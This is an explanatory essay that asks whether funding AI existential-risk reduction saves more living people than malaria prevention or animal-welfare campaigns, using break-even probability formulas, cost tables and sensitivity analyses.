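Counting smaller disasters could strengthen the near-termist case, because work against extinction may also prevent them. One commenter on Lewis's estimate said, for example, that precautions against extinction from engineered pathogens would also reduce the chance of an attack that killed more than 100 million people. He thought smaller disasters were so much more likely than extinction that including them might make the work ten times as valuable.

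On Lewis's assumptions, a tenfold increase to account for smaller disasters seems too high. A 1% chance of extinction kills 76 million people in expectation over the century, so smaller disasters would have to kill another 684 million. That would take nearly seven disasters of 100 million deaths each, or an 18% chance of one that killed half of humanity. The programme would also have to reduce the risk of these disasters by the same share as the risk of extinction. If the risk of extinction were only 0.1%, less than one such disaster of 100 million deaths in expectation would be enough, so the adjustment matters most to people who think extinction is very unlikely.

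Another commenter was sympathetic to the Epicurean view that death isn't bad for the person who dies. On this view, a painless extinction would hardly harm living people, however probable it was. But saving a child from malaria would also lose most of its value, so the view is not a reason to prefer malaria prevention over AI work.

### Does a later date also mean a lower conditional risk?

If AI arrives later, researchers have more time to learn how to control it and governments have more time to write and enforce rules. Slow progress may also give people more experience with weaker systems before they face dangerous ones. If this makes catastrophe less likely, long timelines weaken the near-termist case in two ways, because fewer of today's people will still be alive to save and each of them will be in less danger.

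If the conditional risk were 20% for AI arriving in 10 years and 10% for AI arriving in 45, today's people would lose an average of 7 years of life each in the first case (20% of 35.2 remaining years) and one year in the second (10% of 9.9). The expected loss is about seven times smaller at the later date, but it would be less than four times smaller if the risk were the same at both dates.

The link between timelines and risk also affects how to combine forecasts. If AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years with a 20% risk or in 60 years with a 5% risk, the expected loss is 3.6 years per person. Multiplying the average risk of 12.5% by the average number of life-years remaining when AI arrives gives only 2.4. This understates the loss because the risk is highest when people have the most years left to lose.

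But extra years help only if people use them well. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes a common view that researchers will do most of the safety work at "crunch time", shortly before the dangerous systems arrive, and that work done now adds little. If AI does most of the research by then, decades of earlier, slower human work might hardly change the risk. The post's writer suspects this view reflects a lack of ideas about what to do today, but grants that it has some logic.

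A later arrival of transformative AI could even raise the conditional risk of catastrophe. Cheaper computing power might let many more groups, including careless ones, build dangerous systems. Companies might also reach transformative AI by a different method from today's, and much of the earlier safety research would then no longer apply. Transformative AI has never arrived before, so whether a later date would raise or lower the risk remains a matter of judgement.

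If delay makes AI safer, it can make safety work either less or more valuable, depending on how high the risk starts in the log-odds model. The value of a given shift in the odds to people alive today is proportional to p(1 − p) times their remaining life-years, where p is the conditional risk of catastrophe. For an optimist who thinks this risk is 10% if AI arrives in 10 years and 5% if it arrives in 25, the same shift is worth about two thirds less at the later date. For a pessimist who expects the risk to fall from 90% to 50%, it is worth almost 80% more, because the gain from having a realistic chance of success outweighs the loss of life-years.

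## What does it cost to lower the risk, and what could the money do instead?

Lewis and the 2017 commenter gave estimates that differed a hundredfold for the cost of removing a given share of the risk. Neither had a measurement to support their estimate, because nobody can observe how far a risk like this has fallen. Alexander's 2022 comparison with health charities also lacked such a measurement.

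### A comparison from 2022

Later in 2022, a contributor to a forum for effective altruists tried to fill this gap. He compared several causes on the assumption that only people alive today count:

| Use of the money | Cost per life saved | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 | A proposed funding bar |
| AI risk | $375 | An old 80,000 Hours estimate |
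| Animal welfare | $450 (human equivalent) | A guess that it does ten times as much good as health charities |
| Engineered and natural pandemics | $1,000 | A published estimate, cut about a hundredfold |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | An assumed cost of $25 billion to remove 1% of the risk |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell |

The AI figure starts from an estimate 80,000 Hours had made several years earlier, that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. The contributor had to guess how long the spending would last and chose 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. He also had to guess whether the 1% was relative or absolute, and took it as relative. He then used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk. A 1% relative cut in a 10% risk to eight billion people saves 8 million lives in expectation, so $3 billion works out to $375 per life saved.

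Depending on these two guesses, the same sentence from 80,000 Hours can give costs more than thirty times apart. The cost would be $37.50 per life if the 1% were absolute, and $1,250 if it were relative but the spending had to last a century. The contributor knew of people working on AI risk who thought the risk was much easier to reduce, but he gave their estimates less weight because believing in your work helps you keep going, and people who think a problem is hopeless tend not to work on it.

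The estimates in the other rows are no more certain. He called the animal figure especially rough. The pandemic estimate began at $104,000 per life, and he reduced it to $1,000 partly because its source described it as conservative and partly because the same work would prevent smaller pandemics. The lower figure implies that $2.4 billion would remove 1% of the risk. He meant to assume the same tractability for nuclear war, but he used $25 billion. If he had used $2.4 billion there too, preventing nuclear war would cost about $120 per life, less than a third of the AI figure.

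The general figure, which drew the sharpest complaint, came from a proposal for a fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed. A commenter pointed out that this was a price someone had suggested paying, and that a proposal to save lives for $500 each doesn't show that anyone can do it. The proposer replied that he had started from how much money longtermist donors had and how they should divide it. He said much of his intuition came from "an afternoon of relatively clear thinking", followed by a few days of less careful thought and conversation. He added that some of the projects he favoured would help civilisation recover from a disaster without preventing most of the deaths, so near-termists should value them less.

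Taken at face value, $375 is twelve times better than $4,500, so reducing AI risk clearly beats health charities but is only competitive with animal welfare. The contributor himself drew a weaker conclusion, because he regarded estimates within a factor of ten to a hundred as roughly equal. He thought that strongly favouring existential risk might therefore require caring about future people.

The lead over health charities also shrinks when we count years of life. If the 10% risk is spread evenly over the next 30 years, people alive today would lose an average of about 31 years of life in a catastrophe, and the $3 billion saves those years at about $12 each. If the risk is spread evenly over a century, each year costs $29. Malaria prevention costs about $64 per year of life, so spending on AI risk is only two to five times more cost-effective.

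### What does the next billion buy?

One commenter worried mainly about diminishing returns. He guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was very cost-effective, but he expected donors and governments to spend at least tens of billions over the following decades. A donation today adds to that total, and he thought the later money would probably achieve a tenth to a hundredth as much per dollar as the first billion. In that case, he said, a strict near-termist could easily prefer malaria nets.

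Multiplying the $375 by ten gives $3,750 per life, about the same as for a good health charity. Multiplying it by a hundred gives $37,500, which is barely competitive. The cost per life-year rises from $12 to $120 or $1,200.

He had made the same point in a newsletter the year before, where he estimated that spending on the top priorities for reducing existential risk was under $300 million a year. He thought removing the first percentage point of risk might cost $10 billion, and the next more than $100 billion. With eight billion people alive, that is $125 per expected life saved for the first point and more than $1,250 for the second. He concluded that reducing existential risk could be the top priority even if only the present generation counts, but that it isn't clearly so.

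His best guess was that returns are roughly logarithmic, so that each doubling of total spending removes about the same amount of risk. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to the total already spent, so a dollar given after $10 billion reduces risk by a tenth as much as one given after $1 billion. If saving a life costs $375 after $3 billion has been spent, it would cost $4,500 after $36 billion. If we count life-years and spread the danger over 30 years, the cost-effectiveness of AI work would fall to that of malaria prevention after about $16 billion.

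The contributor doubted that the early money had been so productive. Researchers hadn't yet agreed on what the problem was, so there may have been no easy discoveries to make first. He also wasn't sure that past work had done more good than harm, apart from bringing people into the field. If he is right, returns might rise for a while before they fall. The commenter also allowed for this, but only within about the first $100 million.

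Total spending has probably grown a good deal since. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (July 2026) described the organisation as still rapidly scaling up its work on transformative AI. Higher spending doesn't necessarily make the next grant less effective, because new kinds of useful work may appear as AI systems improve. But a donor can't assume that cost estimates from when the field spent a few hundred million dollars a year still hold.

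### What does a life cost to save today?

Research on health charities is far more detailed. For grants made from 2022 to 2024, GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists an average cost per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage parents to vaccinate infants, and $5,500 for malaria nets. If a typical child has another 60 to 70 years to live, that is about $50 to $90 per year of life.

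These figures are averages, but a donor should compare AI work with what the next dollar would do. GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) explains the difference. In March 2024, for example, it funded malaria medicine in Borno, Nigeria, at around $3,500 per life saved, and the same treatment in Togo at $6,500.

Saving the next life may cost well above the average. In August 2026 GiveWell announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that the grant will avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. GiveWell compares programmes with giving cash to very poor people, and Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, puts these nets at roughly 16 times as good as cash. But since May 2026 GiveWell has been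 willing to fund anything at least six times as good as cash. If saving lives makes up the same share of the benefits for a grant that only just qualifies as it does for the nets, each life costs about $11,000, or nearly $160 per year of life for a child with 70 years ahead.

Coefficient Giving has lowered its standard as well. It used to look for health grants that saved a year of healthy life for about $50, and now accepts $100. Its main reason is that it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, from its principal donors and others, though it warns that this money depends on very volatile assets. Lewars, who advises large donors and declares an interest, connects the change to new fortunes made in AI. By giving the alternatives more money, the AI boom may therefore reduce the good that each extra dollar does there. That won't help the case for AI risk if the same fortunes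 also use up the best opportunities in AI safety.

GiveWell calls its numbers "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally, but its estimate for the Congo grant draws on household surveys and a comparison of child deaths on either side of provincial borders. GiveWell has also hired an independent researcher to repeat that comparison and is still reviewing the results. AI estimates are not based on any comparable evidence. A donor who trusts both sets of estimates equally will probably favour whichever cause has the more optimistic guesses.

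### A model that counts the next few generations

In 2023, a researcher built a more careful model of how large an effect existential risk work needs to have, with results in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost, so averting one is worth the same as giving someone a year of full health. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and ten years with an illness that makes life a fifth worse counts as two. Some analysts adjust the figure for deaths in infancy.

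She gave equal weight to everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until the grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren of today's young adults have died. This is more generous to future people than strict near-termism. She then considered twelve scenarios for a $100 million project. For each, she set four numbers: the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, how much harm it does if it backfires, and how much risk it removes if it works.

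Suppose a project has a 90% chance of affecting the risk and, if it does, a 55% chance of lowering it. If a successful project lowers the risk by two basis points per $1 billion (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points) and one that backfires raises it by a third as much, the expected reduction is 0.9 × (0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 0.67), or about 0.7 basis points per $1 billion. Across the twelve scenarios, the expected reduction ranged from 0.2 to 567 basis points per $1 billion, although she considered the three most favourable scenarios implausible. Lewis's figure of 0.01 basis points per $1 billion is a twentieth of her lowest estimate.

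In the model, malaria nets averted 19.1 DALYs per $1,000. A project that lowered the risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion averted around ten times as many, which would clearly rank it first. A project that lowered the risk by less for the same money was still competitive.

This threshold depends heavily on counting people who aren't born yet. The next table shows what different reductions cost if only today's eight billion people count. In the last two columns, the risk is spread evenly over 30 years and over a century.

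| Risk removed per $1 billion | Source of the figure | Cost per life, if everyone is still alive | Cost per life-year, 30 years | Cost per life-year, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 basis points | Lowest scenario in the 2023 model | $6,250 | $200 | $480 |
| 1 | Highest price in the proposed funding bar | $1,250 | $40 | $96 |
| 1.5 | Ten times better than nets in the 2023 model | $830 | $27 | $64 |
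| 3.3 | AI risk in the 2022 comparison | $375 | $12 | $29 |
| 10 | Lowest price in the proposed funding bar | $125 | $4 | $10 |

If $1 billion removes 1.5 basis points of a risk spread over a century, the work costs $64 per year of life by a strict near-termist's count, the same as malaria prevention. To be ten times as cost-effective, it would have to remove about 15 basis points per $1 billion, or about 6 if all the risk falls within 30 years. So the same work can be clearly the best option for someone who counts the lives of great-grandchildren, but only a reasonable alternative to malaria nets for someone who doesn't.

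Animal welfare is a stronger competitor for the money if animals' suffering matters a lot. In the 2023 model, campaigns to move hens out of cages averted the equivalent of 1,132 human DALYs per $1,000, nearly 60 times as many as malaria nets and more than any existential risk scenario the researcher found plausible. That result assumes that, if hens are conscious, their welfare can vary on average 29% as much as a human's. When she lowered that figure to between 1% and 4%, the campaigns averted 73 DALYs per $1,000, or about $14 each. This is close to the $12 per year of life for AI risk in the 2022 comparison, so the ranking of the two causes depends on how much a hen's suffering matters.

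A strict presentist can set most of this aside, because the campaigns mainly help hens that haven't hatched. Someone who counts those hens also has to consider that human extinction would end factory farming, as a commenter on the 2022 comparison noted. Another commenter estimated that the suffering of farmed animals is 4.6 times as large as all human happiness. If that is right, and if AI left nobody farming animals, preventing extinction could look bad on near-termist grounds. Few people accept that conclusion, but it is inconsistent to count animals when evaluating cage-free campaigns but not when evaluating extinction.

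The 2023 study also tested the effect of caution among donors who dislike the thought that their money might achieve nothing or make matters worse. Even slight caution of this kind made every project with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing. Projects with a 90% chance of doing good, if they had any effect, kept a positive value under small to moderate caution. Donors who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world should value existential risk work more than the simple averages imply, but they still have to worry about projects that might raise the risk.

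### How dates change what the money can do

All these estimates assume that reducing the risk costs the same whenever AI arrives. But new researchers need training, experiments take time, and a law may take years to pass and enforce. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* sets its threshold for transformative AI at about the point where AI could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, partly because plans that mature after that point are likely to be seriously disrupted.

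If AI arrives in two years, nearly everyone alive today will still be alive, but a grant to train doctoral students will have produced almost nothing. If it arrives in 45 years, the students will have had whole careers, but much of what the grant paid for would have been done anyway by the many others who started later, knew more about the systems in question and perhaps had far more money.

Invented numbers show how this interacts with the shrinking number of life-years at stake. Suppose the conditional risk is 10%, and a programme removes 0.1% of it if AI arrives in 2 years, 1% if it arrives in 15, and 0.3% if it arrives in 45:

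| AI arrives in | Remaining life-years per person | Share of the risk removed | Life-years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 43 | 0.1% | 34 million |
| 15 years | 31 | 1% | about 250 million |
| 45 years | 9.9 | 0.3% | 24 million |

The programme does the most good at the middle date, 15 years away. Moving the date from 45 years to 15 puts more life-years at stake and means the programme makes more difference. Moving it from 15 years to 2 raises the number of life-years at stake by about two fifths but cuts the programme's effect by nine tenths.

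The best time to spend depends on the kind of work. Paying a company's staff to apply existing safety measures could help within months, while a new research institute might take ten years to produce results. A donor whose timelines shorten should therefore reconsider which AI work to fund before concluding that all of it has become more valuable. A donor whose timelines lengthen can also invest the money and decide later, when the danger is easier to understand. But if every donor waits, nobody will have trained the people they later want to fund.

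### Does early AI also devalue the alternatives?

A catastrophe would also kill children whom malaria nets had saved. Suppose a saved child would otherwise live another 60 years but faces a 10% chance of a catastrophe in year 10. The child would lose 50 years in the catastrophe, so the expected loss is 5 years, or about 8% of the 60. If saving the child costs $4,500, the cost per expected year of life rises from $75 to $82.

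If the child would otherwise live R more years, and a catastrophe has probability p of happening in year t, the child's expected years fall by a share p × (1 − t/R), which is never more than p. Even a 50% chance of catastrophe in year 10 leaves an average of 35 years and raises the price to $129. So a high risk increases the value of AI work much more than it reduces the value of saving children now.

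Programmes lose more of their expected value when their benefits take longer to arrive. Charities that treat children for parasitic worms expect much of the benefit to come decades later, when the children grow up and earn more. GiveWell discounts such gains at 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that some major change will prevent the expected benefits from arriving.

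In 2022, a critic argued that 1.4 points was far too low if transformative AI counts as a major change. He used a forecast by Cotra that gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, which is 3.8% a year if the chance is the same in each of the 18 years (1 − 0.5^(1/18)). A survey of 738 experts, with a median date of 2059, gave 1.9%. Allowing for other upheavals, he suggested total discount rates of 7% for the first forecast and 5% for the second. An extra dollar earned in 20 years is worth 46 cents today at a 4% discount rate and 26 cents at 7%. He calculated that a 7% rate would cut the value of deworming by 45 to 46%, and a 5% rate by 19%. He admitted that a constant yearly chance was crude, since the forecasts put more of the probability in later years.

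A commenter replied that AI could arrive without ending the benefits. The poorest countries might see little change for years afterwards. If AI made people richer, extra earnings would matter less, but a life saved today might become longer and better. The right discount for life-saving programmes would then be closer to the chance of catastrophe than to the chance of transformative AI. Suppose the child in the example has a 90% chance of escaping catastrophe, and in a fifth of those cases AI leads to medicine that adds 50 years. The expected gain is 9 years, more than the 5 the child loses to the risk. But if people lived longer, a catastrophe would also take more years from everyone else, so that prospect wouldn't necessarily favour malaria prevention over AI work.

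The critic accepted most of this, and later reviews of GiveWell's discount rate recommended smaller changes than his. Joshi, writing for the charity analysts SoGive, would add 0.9 percentage points for catastrophic risk, which with other adjustments brings the total rate to 4.8% and reduces the value of deworming by about 15%. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* tentatively recommends keeping the 1.4 points, because they roughly match other estimates. *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) would raise the total to 4.3%, but stresses how uncertain the inputs are.

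GiveWell's recent decision to accept less cost-effective programmes is separate from the discount rate. GiveWell says it adjusts its cost-effectiveness standard partly according to how much money it expects to have. Coefficient Giving does cite AI as a secondary reason for spending its health money sooner. If transformative AI goes well, it could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid, so a fixed sum does more good before it arrives. Coefficient Giving is also looking into what else transformative AI might mean for its health grants.

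Campaigns for animals fall somewhere between malaria nets and deworming in how much AI could reduce their value, because they try to change farming for years to come and AI might transform farming altogether. One model for dividing donations among causes cuts the expected value of such work by 40% to allow for this. The figure is based on informal conversations with several people who worked on AI or on comparing causes. In the model, raising the cut to 90% wouldn't send much more money to AI.

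Short timelines can therefore change which health programme a near-termist should support without making AI the better cause. They make malaria nets, which save lives within a few years, more attractive relative to deworming. One participant in a forum discussion said it seemed almost like parody for a funder who expected world-changing AI soon to rush money into quick improvements in welfare instead of trying to influence what was about to happen. But he allowed that such a funder might believe nothing useful could be done about AI. The funder's choice would then depend on how much risk the next dollar can remove, which is the number with the least evidence behind it in all these estimates.

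## At what dates and probabilities does AI risk stop coming first?

Nobody knows how much an extra dollar would reduce AI risk. But if we assume a figure, we can calculate how likely and how imminent a catastrophe must be for work on AI risk to save more living people than the best alternative.

### The break-even formula

Suppose a donor has a sum of money, B. Spent on the benchmark at a cost of c per life, it saves B/c lives. Spent on AI risk, it removes a share r of the risk. If the catastrophe would come in T years with probability p, the money saves p × r × N × S(T) of today's people in expectation, where N is the number of people alive today and S(T) is the share of them still alive at T. The two uses save equally many people when p equals

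p* = B / (r × c × N × S(T))

This is the break-even probability. It is an overall probability of catastrophe, not a conditional risk. To count years of life, replace S(T) with L(T), the average remaining life-years, and c with v, the cost of saving one year:

p* = B / (r × v × N × L(T))

The base case uses the inputs of the 2022 comparison: $3 billion removes 1% of the risk, malaria prevention saves a life for $4,500, and 8 billion people are alive. If the child saved would live another 60 years, saving a year of life costs $75. Using the 70 years assumed earlier would lower that to $64 and raise the life-year thresholds by about a sixth. The thresholds below are calculated from these assumptions and are not published estimates.

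Spent on malaria prevention, $3 billion saves about 667,000 lives. Removing a hundredth of a catastrophe that was certain to happen today would save 80 million. Since 667,000 is 0.83% of 80 million, AI work breaks even at a probability of 0.83%. For later dates, the simple model in which today's people have between 0 and 90 years left gives these thresholds:

| Catastrophe in | Break-even probability, counting lives | Break-even probability, counting years of life |
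|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.83% | 1.1% |
| 30 years | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| 45 years | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| 60 years | 2.5% | 10% |
| 75 years | 5% | 40% |

We can also fix the probability and solve for the date. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, as a fraction, and T the number of years until it would happen. In the simple model, AI work breaks even at T = 90 × (1 − 0.0083/p) if we count lives and at T = 90 − √(90/p) if we count years of life. At a 10% risk, AI work at least breaks even if the catastrophe would come within about 83 years, counting lives, or 60 years, counting years of life. These limits fall to 75 and 48 years at a 5% risk, and to 53 and 23 years at 2%. At 1%, the limit is 15 years if we count lives, and AI work never breaks even if we count years of life. The date therefore matters much more to someone who puts the risk at 1% or 2% than to someone who puts it at 10%.

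### Current populations and prices

*Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives the UN's projection of 8.30 billion people for the middle of 2026. GiveWell's top charities save a life for $3,500 to $5,500 on average, or a year of life for roughly $50 to $90. With these figures, and with UN data in place of the simple survival model, the thresholds become:

| Catastrophe in | Share of today's people alive | Break-even, counting lives | Break-even, counting years of life |
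|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100% | 0.7–1.0% | 0.9–1.6% |
| 30 years | 70% | 0.9–1.5% | 2.1–3.8% |
| 45 years | 50% | 1.3–2.1% | 4.1–7.3% |
| 60 years | 30% | 2.2–3.4% | 10–19% |
| 75 years | 11% | 6–9% | 45–80% |

The higher figure in each range comes from the comparison with the most cost-effective charity, which is the hardest to beat. The thresholds change little for catastrophes within 45 years, but they rise for one 75 years away, because fewer of today's people will live that long than the simple model implies.

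However, an extra dollar given to GiveWell in 2025 may have done only half as much good as the average one. GiveWell generally considered programmes at least 8 times as good as its reference level, while the money it granted did about 16 times as much good on average. If the weakest grant that GiveWell now accepts costs about $11,000 per life saved, or $160 per year of life, then a donor whose money would go to that grant needs a probability of only 0.3% for a catastrophe today, or 0.7% for one in 45 years, to put AI risk first when counting lives. When counting years of life, the thresholds are 0.5% and 2.3%.

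### Where AI risk is clearly first

To be "clearly first", AI work needs a tenfold lead, which multiplies every threshold by ten. In the simple model, counting lives, the probability of catastrophe must then be 8.3% if it would happen today, 12.5% if in 30 years, 17% in 45, 25% in 60 and 50% in 75. Counting years of life, the thresholds for the same dates are 11%, 25%, 44%, 100% and 400%, the last of which is impossible to meet.

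For each date and probability, the next table shows the years of life AI work saves per dollar as a multiple of the years malaria prevention saves. "Behind" means the multiple is below 0.1. The calculations use UN survival data, a population of 8.3 billion and a cost of $75 per year of life saved by malaria prevention. They still assume that $3 billion removes 1% of the risk.

| Catastrophe in | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
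|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | behind (0.09) | competitive (0.9) | competitive (4.6) | competitive (9.3) | clearly first (19) | clearly first (46) |
| 15 years | behind (0.06) | competitive (0.6) | competitive (3.2) | competitive (6.4) | clearly first (13) | clearly first (32) |
| 30 years | behind (0.04) | competitive (0.4) | competitive (2.0) | competitive (3.9) | competitive (7.9) | clearly first (20) |
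| 45 years | behind (0.02) | competitive (0.2) | competitive (1.0) | competitive (2.1) | competitive (4.1) | clearly first (10) |
| 60 years | behind (0.01) | behind (0.08) | competitive (0.4) | competitive (0.8) | competitive (1.6) | competitive (4.0) |
| 75 years | behind (under 0.01) | behind (0.02) | behind (0.09) | competitive (0.2) | competitive (0.4) | competitive (0.9) |

At a 20% risk of catastrophe, AI work clearly comes first only if the catastrophe would happen within about 23 years. At a 50% risk, the limit is about 45 years. Beyond about 57 years, AI work would not clearly come first even if the catastrophe were certain.

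AI risk fares better when we count lives. A 10% risk then clearly comes first if the catastrophe is up to about 20 years away, a 20% risk if it is up to about 50 years away, and a 50% risk even if it is 60 years away. A 1% risk stays competitive at every date in the table.

All of this assumes that the money removes the same share of the risk however high the risk is. Suppose instead that it lowers the odds of catastrophe by 1%, and that AI is certain to arrive. Then q(1 − q) replaces p in the formula, where q is the risk of catastrophe if AI arrives. This expression is at most 25%. Counting years of life, AI work clearly comes first for a catastrophe 15 years away only if q(1 − q) is above 16%, which requires q to be between about 20% and 80%. For a catastrophe 30 years away, the threshold is about 25%, so even a q of 50% barely reaches it. If AI has only a 50% chance of arriving, q(1 −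 q)/2 replaces p. That is at most 12.5%, so AI work doesn't clearly come first even at 15 years.

### If the money buys less, or the alternative is better

The base case may overestimate how much risk money can remove. If removing 1% of the risk costs $30 billion instead of $3 billion, every threshold rises tenfold. The commenter who worried about diminishing returns expected later donations to remove no more risk per dollar than that.

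If AI risk is ten times less tractable than in the base case and AI work must come "clearly first", the thresholds rise a hundredfold. Counting lives, the probability of catastrophe would then have to be at least 80% for a catastrophe today and 92% for one in 15 years, and after about 21 years no probability would be high enough. Counting years of life, no probability would be high enough at any date. If reducing the risk costs less than in the base case, the thresholds fall in proportion. For example, if removing 1% of the risk costs $1 billion and we count years of life, AI work comes clearly first for a catastrophe in 30 years if its probability is at least about 8.5%.

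Because p and r only appear multiplied together, a donor can guess their product, the absolute reduction in risk, directly if that is easier. To match malaria prevention in years of life, $1 billion has to remove about 0.4 basis points of risk if the catastrophe would come today, 0.8 if it would come in 30 years, 1.6 in 45 and 18 in 75. Rethink Priorities' (2023) model, which counts the next few generations, includes a scenario in which $1 billion removes 7.2 basis points, the highest figure the group doesn't call implausible. If all of that reduction applied to AI, AI risk work would clearly come first for catastrophes up to about 25 years away, even counting only people alive now.

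Campaigns to free hens from cages are much harder to beat than malaria nets, at least for donors who value benefits to hens that don't exist yet. In the same model, these campaigns are 59 times as good as nets, so comparing AI work with them instead raises every threshold 59-fold. For AI work to break even in years of life, the chance of catastrophe must then be 64% if it would happen today, or 93% if it would happen in 15 years. AI work can't break even at all if the catastrophe is more than about 17 years away.

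These thresholds assume that the campaigns' cost per DALY is the $75 used above divided by 59. If we use the model's own cost for the campaigns instead, about $0.88 per DALY, the threshold for a catastrophe today would be 91%. With the lower weights for hens' welfare that Rethink Priorities also tested, the campaigns are only about four times as good as nets, and AI work breaks even at a probability of about 4% for a catastrophe today and 10% for one in 30 years.

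Giving weight to future people lowers the thresholds. A donor who thinks future generations matter ten times as much in total as the present one can divide the thresholds by roughly ten, or by more if the catastrophe is far off, because the loss of future generations doesn't shrink as today's people die. The commenter on diminishing returns thought that reducing existential risk is the top priority only for people who value future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one.

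### Which assumptions matter most?

The table below ranks the inputs by how much they can change the thresholds. Most of the ranges come from estimates already discussed, and someone else could reasonably choose wider or narrower ones.

| Input | Range | Change in the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Value of cage-free campaigns compared with malaria nets | about equal to 462 times as good | more than 450-fold |
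| Cost of removing 1% of the risk | $1 billion to $100 billion | 100-fold |
| Date of the catastrophe, counting years of life | 0 to 75 years | 50-fold |
| Date of the catastrophe, counting lives | 0 to 75 years | 9-fold |
| Cost of saving a life through a health programme | $3,500 to $11,000 | 3-fold |
| Counting lives or years of life, for a catastrophe in 45 years | one or the other | 3-fold |
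| Number of people alive | 8.0 to 8.3 billion | 4% |

The animal estimates vary this much even though they share most of their sources. *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings* compares three estimates of how many times more cost-effective cage-free campaigns are than the leading health charities: 35, 60 and 1,500. Vasco Grilo's estimate of 1,500 is apparently so high because he used values for severe pain about ten times higher than Rethink Priorities did and didn't allow for campaigns becoming less effective. The writer's replication gave about 100, and he attributed the gap between that and 60 to what he thought was a mistake about how long caged hens lay eggs. A Rethink Priorities researcher replied that the original choice was more conservative, but couldn't say whether it was deliberate.

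If we weight animals by neuron count instead, the campaigns are about as good as malaria nets in the replication. *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken* later estimated that they are 462 times as good as nets, less than a third of its writer's previous estimate. In the base case, if the campaigns are more than about 93 times as good as nets, AI work can't break even in years of life at any date, however likely the catastrophe.

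A strict presentist can ignore the first row, so the cost of reducing the risk matters most. How much dates matter depends on which dates are in dispute. If we count years of life, moving the catastrophe from 15 years away to 45 triples the threshold, which is small compared with the hundredfold disagreement about tractability. Moving it from 45 years away to 75 raises the threshold elevenfold. So two people who disagree about whether AI will arrive in 2040 or 2060 would learn more by arguing about how much the money can reduce the risk, but if one of them thinks it will arrive in 2100, the date may be enough to decide whether AI risk comes first.

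The inputs also depend on one another. Because r usually changes with T, using the same r for every date will overstate the case for using slow projects to guard against an early catastrophe.

### Testing the 1% claim

In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, Nanda treated a 1% chance that AI causes extinction within his lifetime as sufficient. In the base case, a 1% risk never clearly comes first. Counting lives, it at least matches malaria prevention if the catastrophe would come within about 21 years. Counting years of life, it falls slightly short even if the catastrophe would come today, and it falls below a tenth of the value of malaria prevention if the catastrophe is more than nearly 60 years away.

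If we spread the 1% lifetime risk evenly over the next 60 years, AI work saves about 85% as many lives per dollar as malaria prevention and a little over 40% as many years of life. That makes it competitive and reasonable to fund, but a strict near-termist with these inputs would give to malaria charities first. With Nanda's companion figure for pandemics, a 0.1% risk, pandemic work would rank behind malaria prevention at every date in the table unless pandemic risk were much cheaper to reduce.

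For a catastrophe in 30 years, a 1% risk would be enough to put AI work clearly first in years of life saved if about $120 million removed a hundredth of the risk, and in lives saved if about $260 million did. On the old 80,000 Hours estimate of $100 million a year, a 1% risk would be enough if a single year of spending had the full effect, but not if the spending had to continue for 30 years, as the 2022 comparison assumed.

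One participant in the post's discussion defended the claim on roughly these grounds, saying a 1% risk was sufficient when fewer than 500 people in the world were working on the problem. Neglect is a good reason to expect the first funding to accomplish a lot, but the claim then depends on how many people work on AI safety, which changes over time.

In another forum discussion, someone argued that a new Manhattan Project, at $26 billion in today's money, would save living people for $325 each even if it cut existential risk by "a mere 1%". That figure is correct only if "1%" means one percentage point. If the total risk is only 1%, the project would have to eliminate it to save lives at that price. If it removed a hundredth of that risk instead, each life saved would cost $32,500, seven times the cost of saving a life through malaria prevention.

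Nanda's own estimate of the risk is well above 1%. At 10–20%, AI work comes ahead of malaria prevention at most dates in the table, and at 20% it is clearly first if the catastrophe would come within about two decades. He also isn't a strict near-termist, since he ranks people alive today only "somewhat above" those of the near future. If we give the next few generations equal weight, as Rethink Priorities did, and still assume that $3 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk, then a 1% risk over that whole period makes AI work about twice as good as malaria nets.

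### Can numbers this rough rank causes?

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander gave a reason not to worry about such comparisons, which is that "we can't reliably calculate numbers that low". He was discussing spending $30 million to cut risk by 0.0001 percentage points, which is the same price per percentage point as spending $3 billion to remove a hundredth of a 1% risk.

The contributor of the 2022 comparison replied that imprecise estimates are still estimates. A day's work by an average safety researcher must change the risk slightly, presumably by less than 0.0001 points, and people regularly decide whether to do such work. A donor who gives to malaria charities because the AI figures are unreliable is also guessing that AI work does less good than the threshold requires.

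The lack of evidence is a harder objection to answer than the small numbers. One philosopher, whose more optimistic calculation puts the cost of saving a living person through existential risk work at about $9,000, admitted that any such figure rests partly on gut feeling, because there is hardly any evidence of how much a given project lowers the risk. Rethink Priorities (2023) described its own software for comparing causes as "an inadequate tool for definitive comparisons". GiveWell (2017), on a page last updated in April 2025, says that because cost-effectiveness estimates have so many limitations, it also gives significant weight to an organisation's track record and the strength of the evidence. AI safety would do badly on strength of evidence whatever its true value, because nobody can run a trial to test whether a project prevents human extinction.

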